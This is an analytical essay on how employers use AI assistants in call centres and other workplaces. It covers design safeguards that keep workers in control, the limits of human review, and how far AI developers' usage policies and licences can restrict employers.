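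Anthropic's categories describe only the exchange with Claude, not what happens before or after it, so the difference between the two products does not establish that businesses replace workers when they get direct access to a model. A call-centre program's request for a draft reply counts as directive even if an agent then spends three minutes rewriting the draft. Conversely, a manager who has let three analysts go could work closely with Claude on every paragraph of a report they used to write, and Anthropic would class those conversations as augmentation.

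Counting transcripts also gives a lot of weight to programs that send many small requests. Suppose each day a firm's staff have 100 long discussions with a model through an internal tool, and a script uses the same model to label 900 incoming emails. Automation then makes up 90 per cent of the firm's transcripts, even if nobody had labelled the emails before.

The figures also do not show whether employers ignored what Anthropic wanted. Anthropic sells API access for use inside other companies' software, so much of the automated use is presumably intended. The 77 per cent figure supports a more modest point, that a developer who thinks of its model as a conversation partner has only some of its customers in mind.

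### How often do assistive tools change use?

Nobody appears to have counted how often employers turn an assistive tool into something else. naviHealth's targets became public because employees leaked documents and patients went to court. Klarna and Salesforce announced their own savings, and the Australian bank faced a union that could check its claims about calls. Journalists have no reason to report on an employer that keeps a tool's advice optional for ten years. They may also miss one that slowly raises an acceptance target in a workplace without a union, so the known cases could overstate or understate how common the problem is.

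A better estimate would need a sample of employers chosen when they buy a tool, before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers could record the stated purpose, then ask each year which automatic modes were on, what targets staff had and how many people still did the work. Vendors already hold some of this information. The maker of a call-centre assistant could count how many customers switched from requiring an agent's approval to letting the software act alone, and how long after purchase they switched. It would find it much harder to count the supervisors who left that setting untouched but began punishing agents who withheld approval.

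## Can design keep the worker in charge?

A vendor that wants its call-centre assistant to remain an assistant can design the product so that agents must approve each reply before it is sent, the software's actions are easy to undo, or managers cannot see individual agents' figures. Each of these measures prevents some uses, but most work only if agents have time to think and can disagree without getting into trouble, and the employer controls both.

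### The same blog post in two products

Anthropic's products offer some evidence that design affects how much people delegate. In June 2026 Anthropic compared its chat product and Cowork, an agent for general office work, with Claude Code, an agent mainly for programming. A classifier rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, and higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output.

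About a third of the gap arose because people produced different things with Claude Code. The other two-thirds, roughly 0.25 points, arose because they delegated more of the work on the same tasks. For a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Opus, its more capable model, handled 54 per cent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 per cent of the others. That might explain Claude Code's higher score, since people may hand over more to a model they trust. But among conversations that used the smaller Sonnet model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher.

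It is harder to rule out that different people, or people in different moods, choose different products. Someone who uses a programming agent to write a blog post has probably already decided not to spend long on it. Anthropic controlled for the model but not for the user, and its survey suggests that the users differ. Among respondents in similar occupations, women's share of sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower than men's, and their share of automated sessions was 7.3 points lower. Anthropic could compare how the same person handles similar tasks in both products, since it already samples up to 20 sessions per respondent across them. Even then, people might pick Claude Code for the tasks they care least about. Only assigning the product at random would separate its effect from the user's choice.

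The gap is also less than a tenth of the scale's four-point range, though it might be larger if Anthropic had left Cowork out of the comparison. So the product probably nudges people towards delegating, but how much is unclear. Employers often choose the product, so staff who would rather work through 13 rounds may have only the tool for handing over the whole job.

### What workers want to keep for themselves

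Two surveys from 2026 give a better idea of what workers would want a design to protect. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 programmers at Microsoft to describe, in their own words, where they did and didn't want AI in their work. Three language models sorted the 1,535 responses onto a five-level scale, and two researchers checked a sample. AI has no role at level one and only makes suggestions at level two. At level three it may do the work, but nothing takes effect until the programmer approves. At level four it goes ahead unless the programmer stops it, and at level five it acts alone.

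In 74 per cent of responses, the programmer accepted nothing beyond level three. Most would let AI do a lot of the work if someone had to sign off on it. Another 10 per cent accepted an optional veto, and 16 per cent accepted full automation. The programmers were more protective of design and of work with people, such as mentoring, where the typical response allowed AI only to make suggestions.

Programmers who saw a task as part of their professional identity were less willing to give up required approval, while those who found it demanding were more willing. A one-standard-deviation rise in demands was associated with 20 per cent higher odds of giving it up, which would raise the share who would do so from 26 per cent to about 30. This is only a correlation, but if heavier workloads make people more willing to give up approval, an employer could weaken the safeguard by adding work, and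 its staff might then ask for the automatic mode themselves.

These preferences may be out of date. *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same survey, since it reports the same 8,000 invitations and 1,193 replies. Microsoft's programmers received that survey in July 2025. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, and the programmers with more AI experience were already more willing to let AI decide.

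In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of jobs. They surveyed 202 American workers about 171 computer tasks, asking how meaningful each task was and how an AI system should behave when helping with it. They also asked 197 people in technical jobs the second question. They then used a language model to imitate both groups and extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks.

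The tasks that a patent-based index rated as most exposed to AI tended to be those that workers associated with happiness, freedom and new ideas. The result for new ideas is the weakest, because it disappeared when the researchers used only the human ratings. Workers wanted AI to be straightforward, while the technical group preferred it to be polite. In the 16 sectors where this gap was significant, it averaged 1.6 points on a five-point scale. Both groups wanted a system that people could challenge. But few of the technical participants may have built a workplace assistant, so the survey is weak evidence about what vendors intend.

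Based on these results, Ranjit and colleagues suggest designs that leave more of the work with the worker. A marketing specialist might write two or three sentences about the campaign before the software drafts anything, then accept or reject its text one section at a time, with no "Replace all" button. The specialist could also tick a box to reserve part of the job, and the software would only comment on that part. The researchers offer these features as ideas to test, and their survey doesn't show whether they work. They also point out that managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide how far to automate a task before workers have any say.

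### Accept, undo or decide first

If an agent must accept each suggested reply before it is sent, the software can't send one that no agent has had a chance to see. Requiring agents to accept the reply section by section also makes it slightly harder to approve the whole reply without checking it.

An employer can remove this protection most easily through the settings, as with the unmoderated mode in Cisco's contact-centre software. Tools for programmers have similar options. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), an administrator of the coding tool Cursor can allow an action, attach a warning, require an extra check or block it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes Claude Code's permission modes, which range from requiring approval for every dangerous action to requiring none. An employer that uses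 the model through an API doesn't need to change any setting, because there is no accept button unless its own programmers build one. An employer can also keep the button and discipline workers who don't press it often enough.

Workers sometimes turn off approval prompts themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Some of these users had faced hundreds of prompts in a session. Other users did get a prompt but couldn't tell from it what the command would do to their files. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both call this kind of approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

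One remedy is to ask workers to approve only actions that are hard to undo. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out three tiers. The software looks things up without asking, notifies the user when it takes a medium-risk action, such as saving a draft email, and waits for approval before doing anything irreversible or expensive. Workers then see fewer prompts and can repair many of the mistakes they miss.

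But reversible actions protect customers better than they protect the worker's control over decisions. They move the software from level three of the programmers' scale to level four, where it decides unless someone steps in. An employer can prevent workers from stepping in by giving them no time to read the notifications. It can also classify refunds as low-risk, on the grounds that the company can always charge the customer again.

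The guide suggests that software could learn these limits from its users, so that someone who always approves web searches is no longer asked about them. This is convenient for a person working alone. But in a call centre with an acceptance target, agents may accept everything because their supervisor insists, and the software would wrongly learn that it needn't ask them.

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate after an AI showed them a wrong answer, and it recommends making reviewers form a view before they see the AI's recommendation. In a call centre, an agent might have to choose "refund" or "no refund" before the software's advice appears. This also produces a record of what the agent thought, which an accept button doesn't.

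The first judgment takes time, however. If it adds 20 seconds to a six-minute chat, each agent can handle about 5 per cent fewer chats, and if the employer keeps the old target, agents will soon click "refund" every time to reach the next screen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends asking reviewers for a reason when they agree with the software, not only when they disagree, so that agreeing isn't quicker. Agents in a hurry can get round that too, by pasting the same sentence into the box.

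### How well people review what AI proposes

In experiments, people often approve things they should reject. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, participants picked candidates of different races about equally often. When the AI was severely biased, they followed it about 90 per cent of the time, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

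Professionals in a European Commission experiment deferred less to AI advice but did not review it much better. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave about 1,400 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany either fair or biased AI advice on hiring or lending decisions. The staff followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. According to the European Commission, participants said in interviews that they put their company's interests before fairness.

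The professionals therefore rejected nearly half of the advice without getting better at rejecting the biased half. A vendor or employer that counted only how often reviewers disagreed would have thought the review was working. The test of a review is whether reviewers disagree more often when the software is wrong, and someone has to know the right answer to measure this.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested how people responded to actions they clearly should have refused because the AI agent was overreaching. When prompted about such an action, participants approved it 40, 46 or 67 per cent of the time, depending on which of three control systems they had. The rate was highest among people who had written rules for the agent in advance. But those rules determined which actions they were asked about, so the higher rate doesn't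 show that writing rules made anyone careless.

All of this comes from experiments in which nobody's job was at stake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical research on the subject uses controlled, rather artificial checking tasks. Reviewers at work may know their cases better than study participants do, and they don't always grow more deferential. For instance, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits.

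People can also review well with AI if the software helps them check its answers. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court that reviews unanswered lawsuits over consumer debts (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). For each legal requirement, such as proof of the date of the last payment, the assistant gives a recommendation and quotes the passage in the file that supports it. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then had each review 12 cases, with or without the assistant.

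Students with the assistant were correct more often, by about 5.3 percentage points, and spent 26 per cent less time on each requirement. They followed some bad recommendations but caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's staff have about four.

### Seconds per case

Four minutes is very little time to check an average file, which runs to about 55 pages and has to meet more than a dozen requirements. It allows less than 20 seconds for each requirement, or about four seconds a page. Going by Worledge and colleagues' figures, even students with the assistant spent about 37 seconds on each requirement. Experienced staff are presumably faster, but the court had granted all 92 requests in one random sample, including six in which the researchers found defects that should have prevented a judgment. The court had reached this point without AI,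 because it had too many cases.

A quota can do the same to a call centre. Suppose an agent spends seven hours a day, or 25,200 seconds, reviewing replies the software has drafted. A glance takes 10 seconds, and a careful check takes 90 because the agent has to open the customer's file. If the agent has an average of *s* seconds per reply, they can check (*s* − 10)/80 of the replies carefully and have to glance at the rest.

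| Replies per agent per day | Seconds per reply | Share the agent can check carefully |
|---|---|---|
| 280 | 90 | 100% |
| 400 | 63 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 19% |
| 2,000 | 13 | 3% |

If 5 per cent of the drafts are wrong, an agent who reviews 1,000 a day will face 50 bad ones. If the agent checks only a fifth of the drafts carefully, and catches every mistake in those but none in the rest, about 40 bad drafts will reach customers with the agent's approval. An employer can cause this without setting a quota, by letting staff numbers fall. Ten agents who share 4,000 replies over a seven-hour day have 63 seconds for each reply. If six of them leave and the software stays the same, the other four have 25 seconds.

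These times are invented, and the software could improve the worker's chances of catching errors by marking the drafts it rates least reliable. But hurrying may also make the checks worse. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that participants relied more on AI advice under time pressure, which appeared to make wrong advice more damaging.

A vendor could respond by limiting batch processing, in which a worker approves many items with one click. The simplest limit is to show one reply at a time, but an agent could still approve 200 unread replies by pressing the button 200 times. A stronger limit would keep the approve button inactive for 60 seconds per reply, so that nobody could approve more than 420 in a seven-hour day. The agent might still not read the replies, but the employer would gain nothing by demanding 1,000 a day.

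Such a limit has drawbacks for workers too. Some replies need only five seconds, and grouping similar requests can be a sensible way to reduce prompts. An employer that dislikes the limit can ask the vendor for an exemption, or use an API to build its own screen with an "Approve all" button.

### Who sees the figures

In autumn 2020 Microsoft made Productivity Score generally available to companies that used its office software. Microsoft had described the product as "not a work monitoring tool", Silicon UK reported. But by default managers could look up which individual employees sent fewer emails or took less part in group chats, according to a Guardian story quoted by 9to5Mac (2020). The Independent's *Microsoft tool lets employers watch staff and award ‘productivity scores’* noted that the product was switched on unless a company opted out. On 24 November Wolfie Christl, a researcher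 at the digital rights group Cracked Labs, criticised the product in a series of tweets that the press picked up.

A week later, Microsoft (2020) announced that it was removing users' names. The preview version had shown named employees' activity over 28 days. The five measures of how people worked, such as communication and meetings, would now cover only the organisation as a whole. Three technical measures would still identify devices so that IT staff could fix them. Microsoft also changed the interface to make clear that the score described the organisation and not its employees.

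After the change, a manager could no longer get names from Productivity Score by altering a setting. The public criticism probably helped bring this about, as did the fact that companies bought the office software mainly for other reasons. But the promise covered only this product, so an employer could still count emails on its own server or buy monitoring software from another company.

Group figures can also reveal individuals in a small workplace. Suppose five agents receive the same number of suggestions and accept 70 per cent of them on average. One goes on holiday, and the other four average 80 per cent. If the four haven't changed their habits, the absent agent must have accepted 30 per cent, since 5 × 70 − 4 × 80 = 30. A vendor can prevent this by withholding figures for small groups. Christl, quoted by MobileSyrup, objected more broadly that even group data can shift power from employees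 to organisations. A manager who sees that one site accepts fewer suggestions than another can press everyone there to accept more.

Software with worker-held data would go further, storing an agent's edits, rejections and response times where only the agent could open or share them. This would stop the employer from using corrections to rank staff or train a replacement without the agent's permission. But the employer usually owns the computer and the account, and a supervisor can ask to see the figures at the next pay review. An agent who refuses will look as though they have something to hide. If the employer built the tool on an API, the employer can also log everything on its own servers before the data reaches the agent's private store.

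Keeping the data private also makes rubber-stamping harder to detect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends judging whether human approval works by measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject the software's proposals. It also recommends testing whether reviewers notice harmless but wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect. A call centre could use this data to find out whether its agents have enough time to review proposals, or to punish the slowest and most sceptical agents.

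A vendor could reduce this risk by calculating the results for a whole site and giving them to managers and workers' representatives together. If agents missed 80 per cent of the planted errors, both sides would learn that the review was a formality without learning which agents had missed the most. The employer would still have to act on the results.

### What an unwilling employer cannot switch off

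Protections are most likely to survive when the vendor runs the product itself and leaves the risky feature out. If the assistant has no automatic mode, an administrator can't turn one on. If it never records which agent rejected a suggestion, a manager can't get the list. A daily cap on approvals also survives if the vendor's server enforces it and the sales team doesn't grant exemptions. The employer can escape these limits by switching to a rival or building its own tool. That may cost a small call centre more than it would gain, but it is an ordinary project for a large bank. The vendor can also abandon the limits later, as Zendesk did when it let administrators approve some actions in advance.

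An employer can leave acceptance buttons, undo periods and required first judgments on the screen and still take the decision away from the agent by allowing only 13 seconds per reply. Policies or laws that require human review have the same problem if they don't specify how much time the reviewer gets. Workers keep control of the data they hold only where they can refuse to hand them over, and the software can't give them that power.

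Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, want to apply the methods of UTOPIA and similar projects to AI, but they write that workplaces are full of conflicts that "design as such cannot solve". Ranjit and colleagues suggest better interfaces, but they also recommend consultation and collective bargaining over which tasks an employer may automate.

The daily cap is the only one of these features that directly affects how many people an employer needs. If each agent can approve at most 420 replies a day, an employer that sends 4,000 a day needs ten agents, however fast the software writes. The cap is therefore the closest a vendor can come to building job protection into an assistant, and it is probably also the hardest feature to sell.

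## Can usage policies and licences restrict an employer?

A vendor can leave an automatic mode out of its software, but no feature can stop a supervisor from punishing agents who reject the software's suggestions. A contract could at least forbid such punishment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have usage policies with rules on employment and surveillance. These rules require a person to check some decisions about workers, but they do little to keep a tool assistive and leave employers free to replace staff with it.

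### What the four policies require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) on 12 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024. Version 2.0 of Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers of its AI services dates from 1 April 2025.

| Developer | Employment decisions | Monitoring | Inferring emotions |
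|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" | No monitoring of private or sensitive information "without their authorization" | Banned in workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Anthropic | A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the AI's recommendation, and the worker must know that AI was involved | No tracking of people's movements or communications without consent | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
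| Google | No automated decisions that seriously harm individual rights "without human supervision" | No tracking or monitoring without consent | No specific rule |
| Microsoft | No decisions or actions affecting employment opportunities "without appropriate human oversight" | No "ongoing surveillance" without "valid consent" | Banned |

Anthropic's rules are the most specific. They cover hiring, dismissal, evaluating a worker's performance and "setting or changing shifts, hours, or pay". A human reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output and the authority to change it. The other three companies name employment as a sensitive area but don't define human review, supervision or oversight.

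In 2025, Anthropic said that its high-risk requirements applied when Claude's outputs were "consumer-facing", and not to dealings between businesses. An employer that used Claude to plan its staff's shifts could have argued that no consumer was involved. The current requirements apply to anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but this one appears to extend the requirements to more uses by employers.

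Anthropic's requirements still leave a large gap because they exempt internal summaries and analysis that are not themselves the final recommendation. A manager could have Claude summarise a year of complaints about each agent, then read only the summaries and decide whom to dismiss. Because the manager made the decision, the requirements may not apply, even if a badly chosen complaint in the summary determined the outcome. UnitedHealth similarly defends nH Predict by pointing out that a physician makes every denial.

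Consent is a weak protection at work. A call centre can include a consent form with the employment contract, and an applicant who needs the job will probably sign it. Microsoft requires consent to be "valid", but neither its code nor the other policies specify whether a worker must be able to refuse without losing the job.

The rules on emotions leave employers less room. OpenAI's and Microsoft's bans on inferring emotions make no exception for consent, though Anthropic allows analysis that individuals have agreed to. The software in the Indian call centres judged emotion partly from tone of voice. A vendor that built this feature on Microsoft's AI services would appear to break Microsoft's code, which gives speech patterns as an example of what may not be used to infer emotions. Whether the feature broke OpenAI's policy might depend on whose emotions it judged, because that ban covers workplaces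 and the customer may be at home.

### Why an employer can still cut jobs

None of the four policies forbids employers from replacing staff with AI. Anthropic's requirement for human review exempts "business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual". A company that cuts 20 jobs because Claude now answers the calls therefore doesn't need that review, but if it asks Claude which 20 people to dismiss, a qualified person must review the answer.

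The four invented call-centre employers could all comply. Ordinary software can count how often agents follow suggestions, and a supervisor decides what to do about a low score. Under Anthropic's and Microsoft's rules, an employer that sends replies automatically has to tell customers they are dealing with AI, but doesn't have to keep any human agents.

Human-review rules can protect some jobs as a side effect. Anthropic's policy protects customers from wrongful refusals by requiring a qualified person to review a recommendation to refuse an insurance claim. But where the law permits, an insurer can pay a claim in full without review. If it approves 80 per cent of its claims in full, it could automate those and keep staff only for the remaining 20 per cent.

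### From a suspected breach to a remedy

If an employer has Claude score its call agents every week and automatically dismisses the lowest scorers without anyone checking, it breaks Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic can act only if it finds out. Anthropic can easily recognise a prompt asking for a ranking of employees, but would find it much harder to notice that nobody reviewed the scores, because any review would take place on the employer's own systems after Claude had answered. Google looks for misuse with automated systems and human reviewers, and OpenAI's business terms allow it to use customers' content to enforce its policies, but neither method can show what a manager did with the output.

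Until November 2022, OpenAI required customers to register their applications, according to the changelog in its usage policies. OpenAI could learn from registration what a product was for, but not what a supervisor's habits were. Since November 2026, platforms that give others direct access to OpenAI's models have needed its approval. A vendor that builds those models into a call-centre assistant doesn't need approval just for doing so.

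Proving a breach requires the employer's records, such as who opened each agent's file and for how long. A developer may learn more from an employee's complaint or a court case than from its own logs. The employer can reply that a manager approved every dismissal. It could make this argument under OpenAI's business terms, which make the customer responsible for checking outputs, with human review "as appropriate".

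A developer needs much less evidence to suspend an account. If Anthropic merely suspects a violation, it can warn the customer, slow or limit its access, or cut it off. Microsoft can remove access at its "sole discretion". OpenAI can also withhold access, though it lets customers appeal.

But when employers use a tool through a vendor, suspending the vendor's account can also punish employers that followed the rules. If one of 50 call centres sharing the account breaks the rules, the other 49 lose access too. The developer would probably ask the vendor to deal with that call centre, which is easier if the vendor's own contracts include the developer's rules. Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2025) shows a software vendor doing this by linking to Microsoft's code and acceptable use policy. Copies of a developer's rules can go out of date, though. The data company Databricks hosts a copy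 of OpenAI's policy from November 2025, which requires human review for high-stakes "decisions", where OpenAI now writes "actions".

When a model runs on Anthropic's own servers, a lawsuit would be slower than closing the account and might achieve less. Anthropic applies its policy to the end users of products built on Claude, but a court might doubt that a call centre had agreed to terms it never saw. Even if Anthropic won, contract damages normally compensate the claimant for its own loss, and Anthropic loses nothing when another company unfairly dismisses a worker. Anthropic could also ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the breach.

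How the employer gets the model determines which of these steps are possible.

| Route | Who can detect a breach | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's API, with logs | The developer, by searching recent prompts | The developer |
| Developer's API, with zero data retention | The developer, but only by screening requests as they arrive | The developer |
| Cloud reseller | Mainly the reseller | The reseller, or the developer by withdrawing the model |
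| Open-weight model on the employer's machines | Only someone with inside information | A court |

Under zero data retention, the developer doesn't store prompts or replies after processing them, so it can't look back for patterns of misuse. For example, a single request to score an employee may look harmless, but the same request every Friday, followed by a dismissal letter for whoever scored lowest, would look like a breach. When an employer buys access through a cloud reseller such as AWS, the developer doesn't see the employer's prompts at all.

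An employer using an open-weight model can ignore the usage policy indefinitely unless someone reports the violation, and then the developer has to rely on a court to enforce the policy.

### Who owns the weights and the answers?

A developer that sues to enforce its terms may have a weak case. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that American law may not support many of the restrictions developers attach to their models.

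Henderson and Lemley begin with copyright. A copyright owner can allow people to copy a work on certain conditions. Someone who copies it in breach of those conditions may infringe the copyright, so the owner can sue even a person who never signed anything. But this works only if the work is copyrighted, and Henderson and Lemley think that model weights and outputs largely aren't. Developers generally don't claim to own what their models write, and under current law they probably couldn't. A court could regard the weights as purely functional, more like a procedure than a piece of writing.

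The developer could instead sue for breach of contract. In the United States, contract claims usually come under state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", some state-law claims that duplicate copyright protection. A court might therefore refuse to let a developer use a contract to control material that copyright leaves free to copy. Courts in different parts of the country disagree about how far preemption extends. Henderson and Lemley also see little help for developers in federal laws against bypassing digital locks and breaking into computers.

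"The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions" argues that bans on building competing models will probably be harder to enforce than rules on responsible use. A rule about how an employer treats its staff should be less likely than either to be preempted by copyright law, since it has little to do with copying, though no court appears to have tested one in an AI contract. Even if the paper is right, a developer can still close an employer's account, because it doesn't need a copyright to stop running a model for someone.

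Henderson and Lemley don't think that every restriction should be enforceable. Some discourage honest research or protect developers from competition, and they would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid. They acknowledge that this leaves developers with fewer ways to prevent harm. Legislation would at least protect workers without depending on a software company's willingness to sue its customer.

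In 2025, Henderson and Lemley reported that developers had suspended some accounts but that none had sought financial penalties or injunctions to enforce these terms. The policies that took effect in November 2026 still rely mainly on cutting off access. OpenAI also mentions "other penalties", but neither its policy nor Anthropic's sets a sum that an employer must pay for skipping human review. It is unclear whether any developer has sought damages since 2025, partly because a claim in private arbitration might never become public.

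### Standard terms, negotiated contracts and downloadable models

Most small customers accept a developer's standard terms or go without the tool. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms for 86 widely available tools. The overwhelming majority allowed the provider, but not the user, to change the terms at any time, and 51 per cent required arbitration. Many also limited the damages a user could claim.

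A developer whose terms let it change its usage policy could require every customer, within about a month, to let workers reject the tool's suggestions. Anthropic gave about five weeks' notice of its latest policy, and OpenAI gave 30 days. But the developer could delete the rule just as easily, and workers who relied on it would have no say.

A large employer and a vendor can negotiate a contract that is harder to escape. Both sides sign it, so the employer can't easily say it never saw the rule. They can name an auditor, agree in advance on what happens after a breach, and bar either side from changing the rule alone.

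Some customers can also negotiate looser restrictions. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions for some government customers, and OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners. The best-known disputes over such limits, at Anthropic and Microsoft, have involved military customers. But an ordinary bank that wants 20,000 seats has far more bargaining power than a call centre that wants 100, and it could use that power to remove a rule that protects its staff.

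Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) are an attempt to restrict how people use models they can download. The licence for BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, is an early example. It forbids several uses, including fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

Suppose a consultancy downloads a model with this kind of licence, adapts it for call centres and gives a copy to an employer without mentioning the licence. If copyright protects the weights, the developer may be able to sue the employer for infringement. If it doesn't, the developer can sue only the consultancy, because the employer never agreed to the licence. The consultancy may be small, abroad or out of business. Henderson and Lemley's argument therefore matters more for downloadable models than for hosted ones,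 where the developer can cut off access without going to court.

Poor drafting can weaken a restriction further. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* applies to a family of models for medical software. It lists automated decisions about employment among banned uses, but that list covers content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead". A hospital that openly used such a model to rank its nurses could argue that it hadn't misled anyone. Google probably meant to forbid more, but a court would start from the policy's wording.

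### A clause that lets staff reject a suggestion

A vendor of a call-centre assistant could add one sentence to its contract with an employer:

> The Customer must let every Worker reject or change any Suggestion, and must not penalise a Worker for doing so.

"Suggestion" is fairly easy to define as any text or action that the software proposes before it takes effect. But an employer could then comply by switching on automatic replies, because agents can't reject suggestions they never see. The contract would also have to require agents to approve replies, at least the kinds they handled when the employer bought the software.

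"Penalise" is harder. It should include withholding a bonus, because a reward for accepting 80 per cent of suggestions costs money to anyone who accepts fewer. It should probably also include a quota that leaves no time to disagree. But the employer needs to be able to act when an agent rejects a correct suggestion and gives a customer the wrong refund. A fair rule would be:

> The Customer must treat a wrong answer in the same way whether the Worker wrote it or accepted it from the Software.

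If an employer blames agents only for mistakes in replies they wrote themselves, agents take a risk when they disagree with the software and none when they agree. A cautious agent will then accept every answer, even if the agent and the software are each wrong 5 per cent of the time. The equal-treatment rule, under which agents are equally responsible for mistakes in the replies they accept, gives them a reason to check the software's answers as well.

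An audit would need the vendor's records of who rejected suggestions and the employer's records of discipline, pay and shifts. Suppose a call centre has 100 agents and disciplines ten of them in a year, and six of those ten are among the 20 agents who rejected the most suggestions. If discipline had nothing to do with rejections, six or more would fall in that group only about four times in a thousand. That would justify asking questions, but it wouldn't prove a breach, because the group might contain many beginners, who make more mistakes because they are inexperienced. In a centre with ten agents, an audit would have too few cases to reveal much.

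These records are the same individual figures that a careful vendor might want to keep from managers. An outside auditor could compare the two sets and report only the result, but someone would have to pay for the work.

The remedy also needs careful wording. Ordinary damages would do little, because the vendor loses no money when an employer disciplines an agent for disagreeing. The contract could set the damages in advance, but English and American courts can refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the interest it protects. Requiring the employer to cancel the sanction and repay the worker's lost wages would be more useful. Suspending the software could hurt agents who find it helpful, and the vendor has a strong reason not to do it, since a centre with 100 agents pays $136,800 a year at the Intercom prices described earlier.

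Many call centres work for other companies, so the vendor's customer may not employ the agents. Klarna, for example, got most of its agents through outsourcing firms. "Worker" should therefore include agency and subcontracted staff. The customer should have to put the same clause in its contracts with those firms and be responsible to the vendor for any breach. Otherwise Klarna could keep its promise while an outsourcing firm's supervisor enforced an 80 per cent target.

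Finally, workers need a way to enforce the clause themselves, because the vendor may prefer to keep its customer. English and American law both allow two parties to give an outsider the right to enforce their contract, if they make this intention clear. Commercial contracts often rule it out. The vendor would have to remove that standard wording and add:

> Any Worker may enforce this clause against the Customer or the Worker's employer.

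The second part works only if the outsourcing firm has agreed to it, which is another reason to put the clause in every contract. Workers also have to know about the clause, so the employer should have to give them a copy. Many would still hesitate to sue their employer over a low score. A union could make the right easier to use, though it would usually need an agreement with the employer to do so.

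### Why a promise to keep staff is harder

A vendor that wanted to prevent job cuts might forbid an employer to reduce staff "because of the Software". The employer could nearly always give another reason, such as fewer calls or the loss of a client, and the vendor would find this as hard to check as Salesforce's account of its smaller support team.

Forbidding dismissals would be clearer, but a call centre with high turnover could still shrink by not replacing agents who leave. A fixed minimum of 100 agents would prevent this, but the employer would have to pay all 100 even if half its customers went elsewhere. The contract could instead require one agent for every 300 contacts a month, which would adjust to demand. However, that would cancel the saving from faster work, because the employer would still need as many agents for the same number of contacts.

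Such a clause would be even harder to sell. Suppose each of the 100 agents costs the employer $2,000 a month, and the software lets 80 agents do the same work. At Intercom's prices for seats and Copilot, the employer's monthly bill for agents and software would fall from $200,000 to $169,120 if it cut 20 jobs, but rise to $211,400 if it promised to keep all 100 agents. Even if the vendor gave its software away, an employer that made this promise would pay $30,880 more each month than if it bought a rival's software at the same prices and cut the jobs.

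The employer might accept this if faster replies brought in enough business. If its contacts grew by a quarter, it would need all 100 agents anyway and the promise would cost it nothing. So the clause would be easiest to sell to growing companies, whose agents were least likely to lose their jobs.

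## What happened when developers enforced their limits?

In two well-documented disputes, a developer enforced its limits against a state. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off part of an Israeli military unit's access to its cloud, and in February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Neither dispute concerned staffing or any worker's job, but both tested how much leverage a developer has over a powerful customer, and both left a far better public record than a dispute between a vendor and a call centre would.

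### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Amnesty International, the unit used the system to collect, replay and analyse millions of civilian calls from Gaza and the West Bank.

Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy. Microsoft said its standard terms already prohibited this type of use, but it started the review only in response to a newspaper story.

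On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* quotes him mentioning the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, the reviewers examined the company's own business records rather than the stored files. Such records can show how much storage a customer uses and where, but not whether the files contain phone calls. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft couldn't get.

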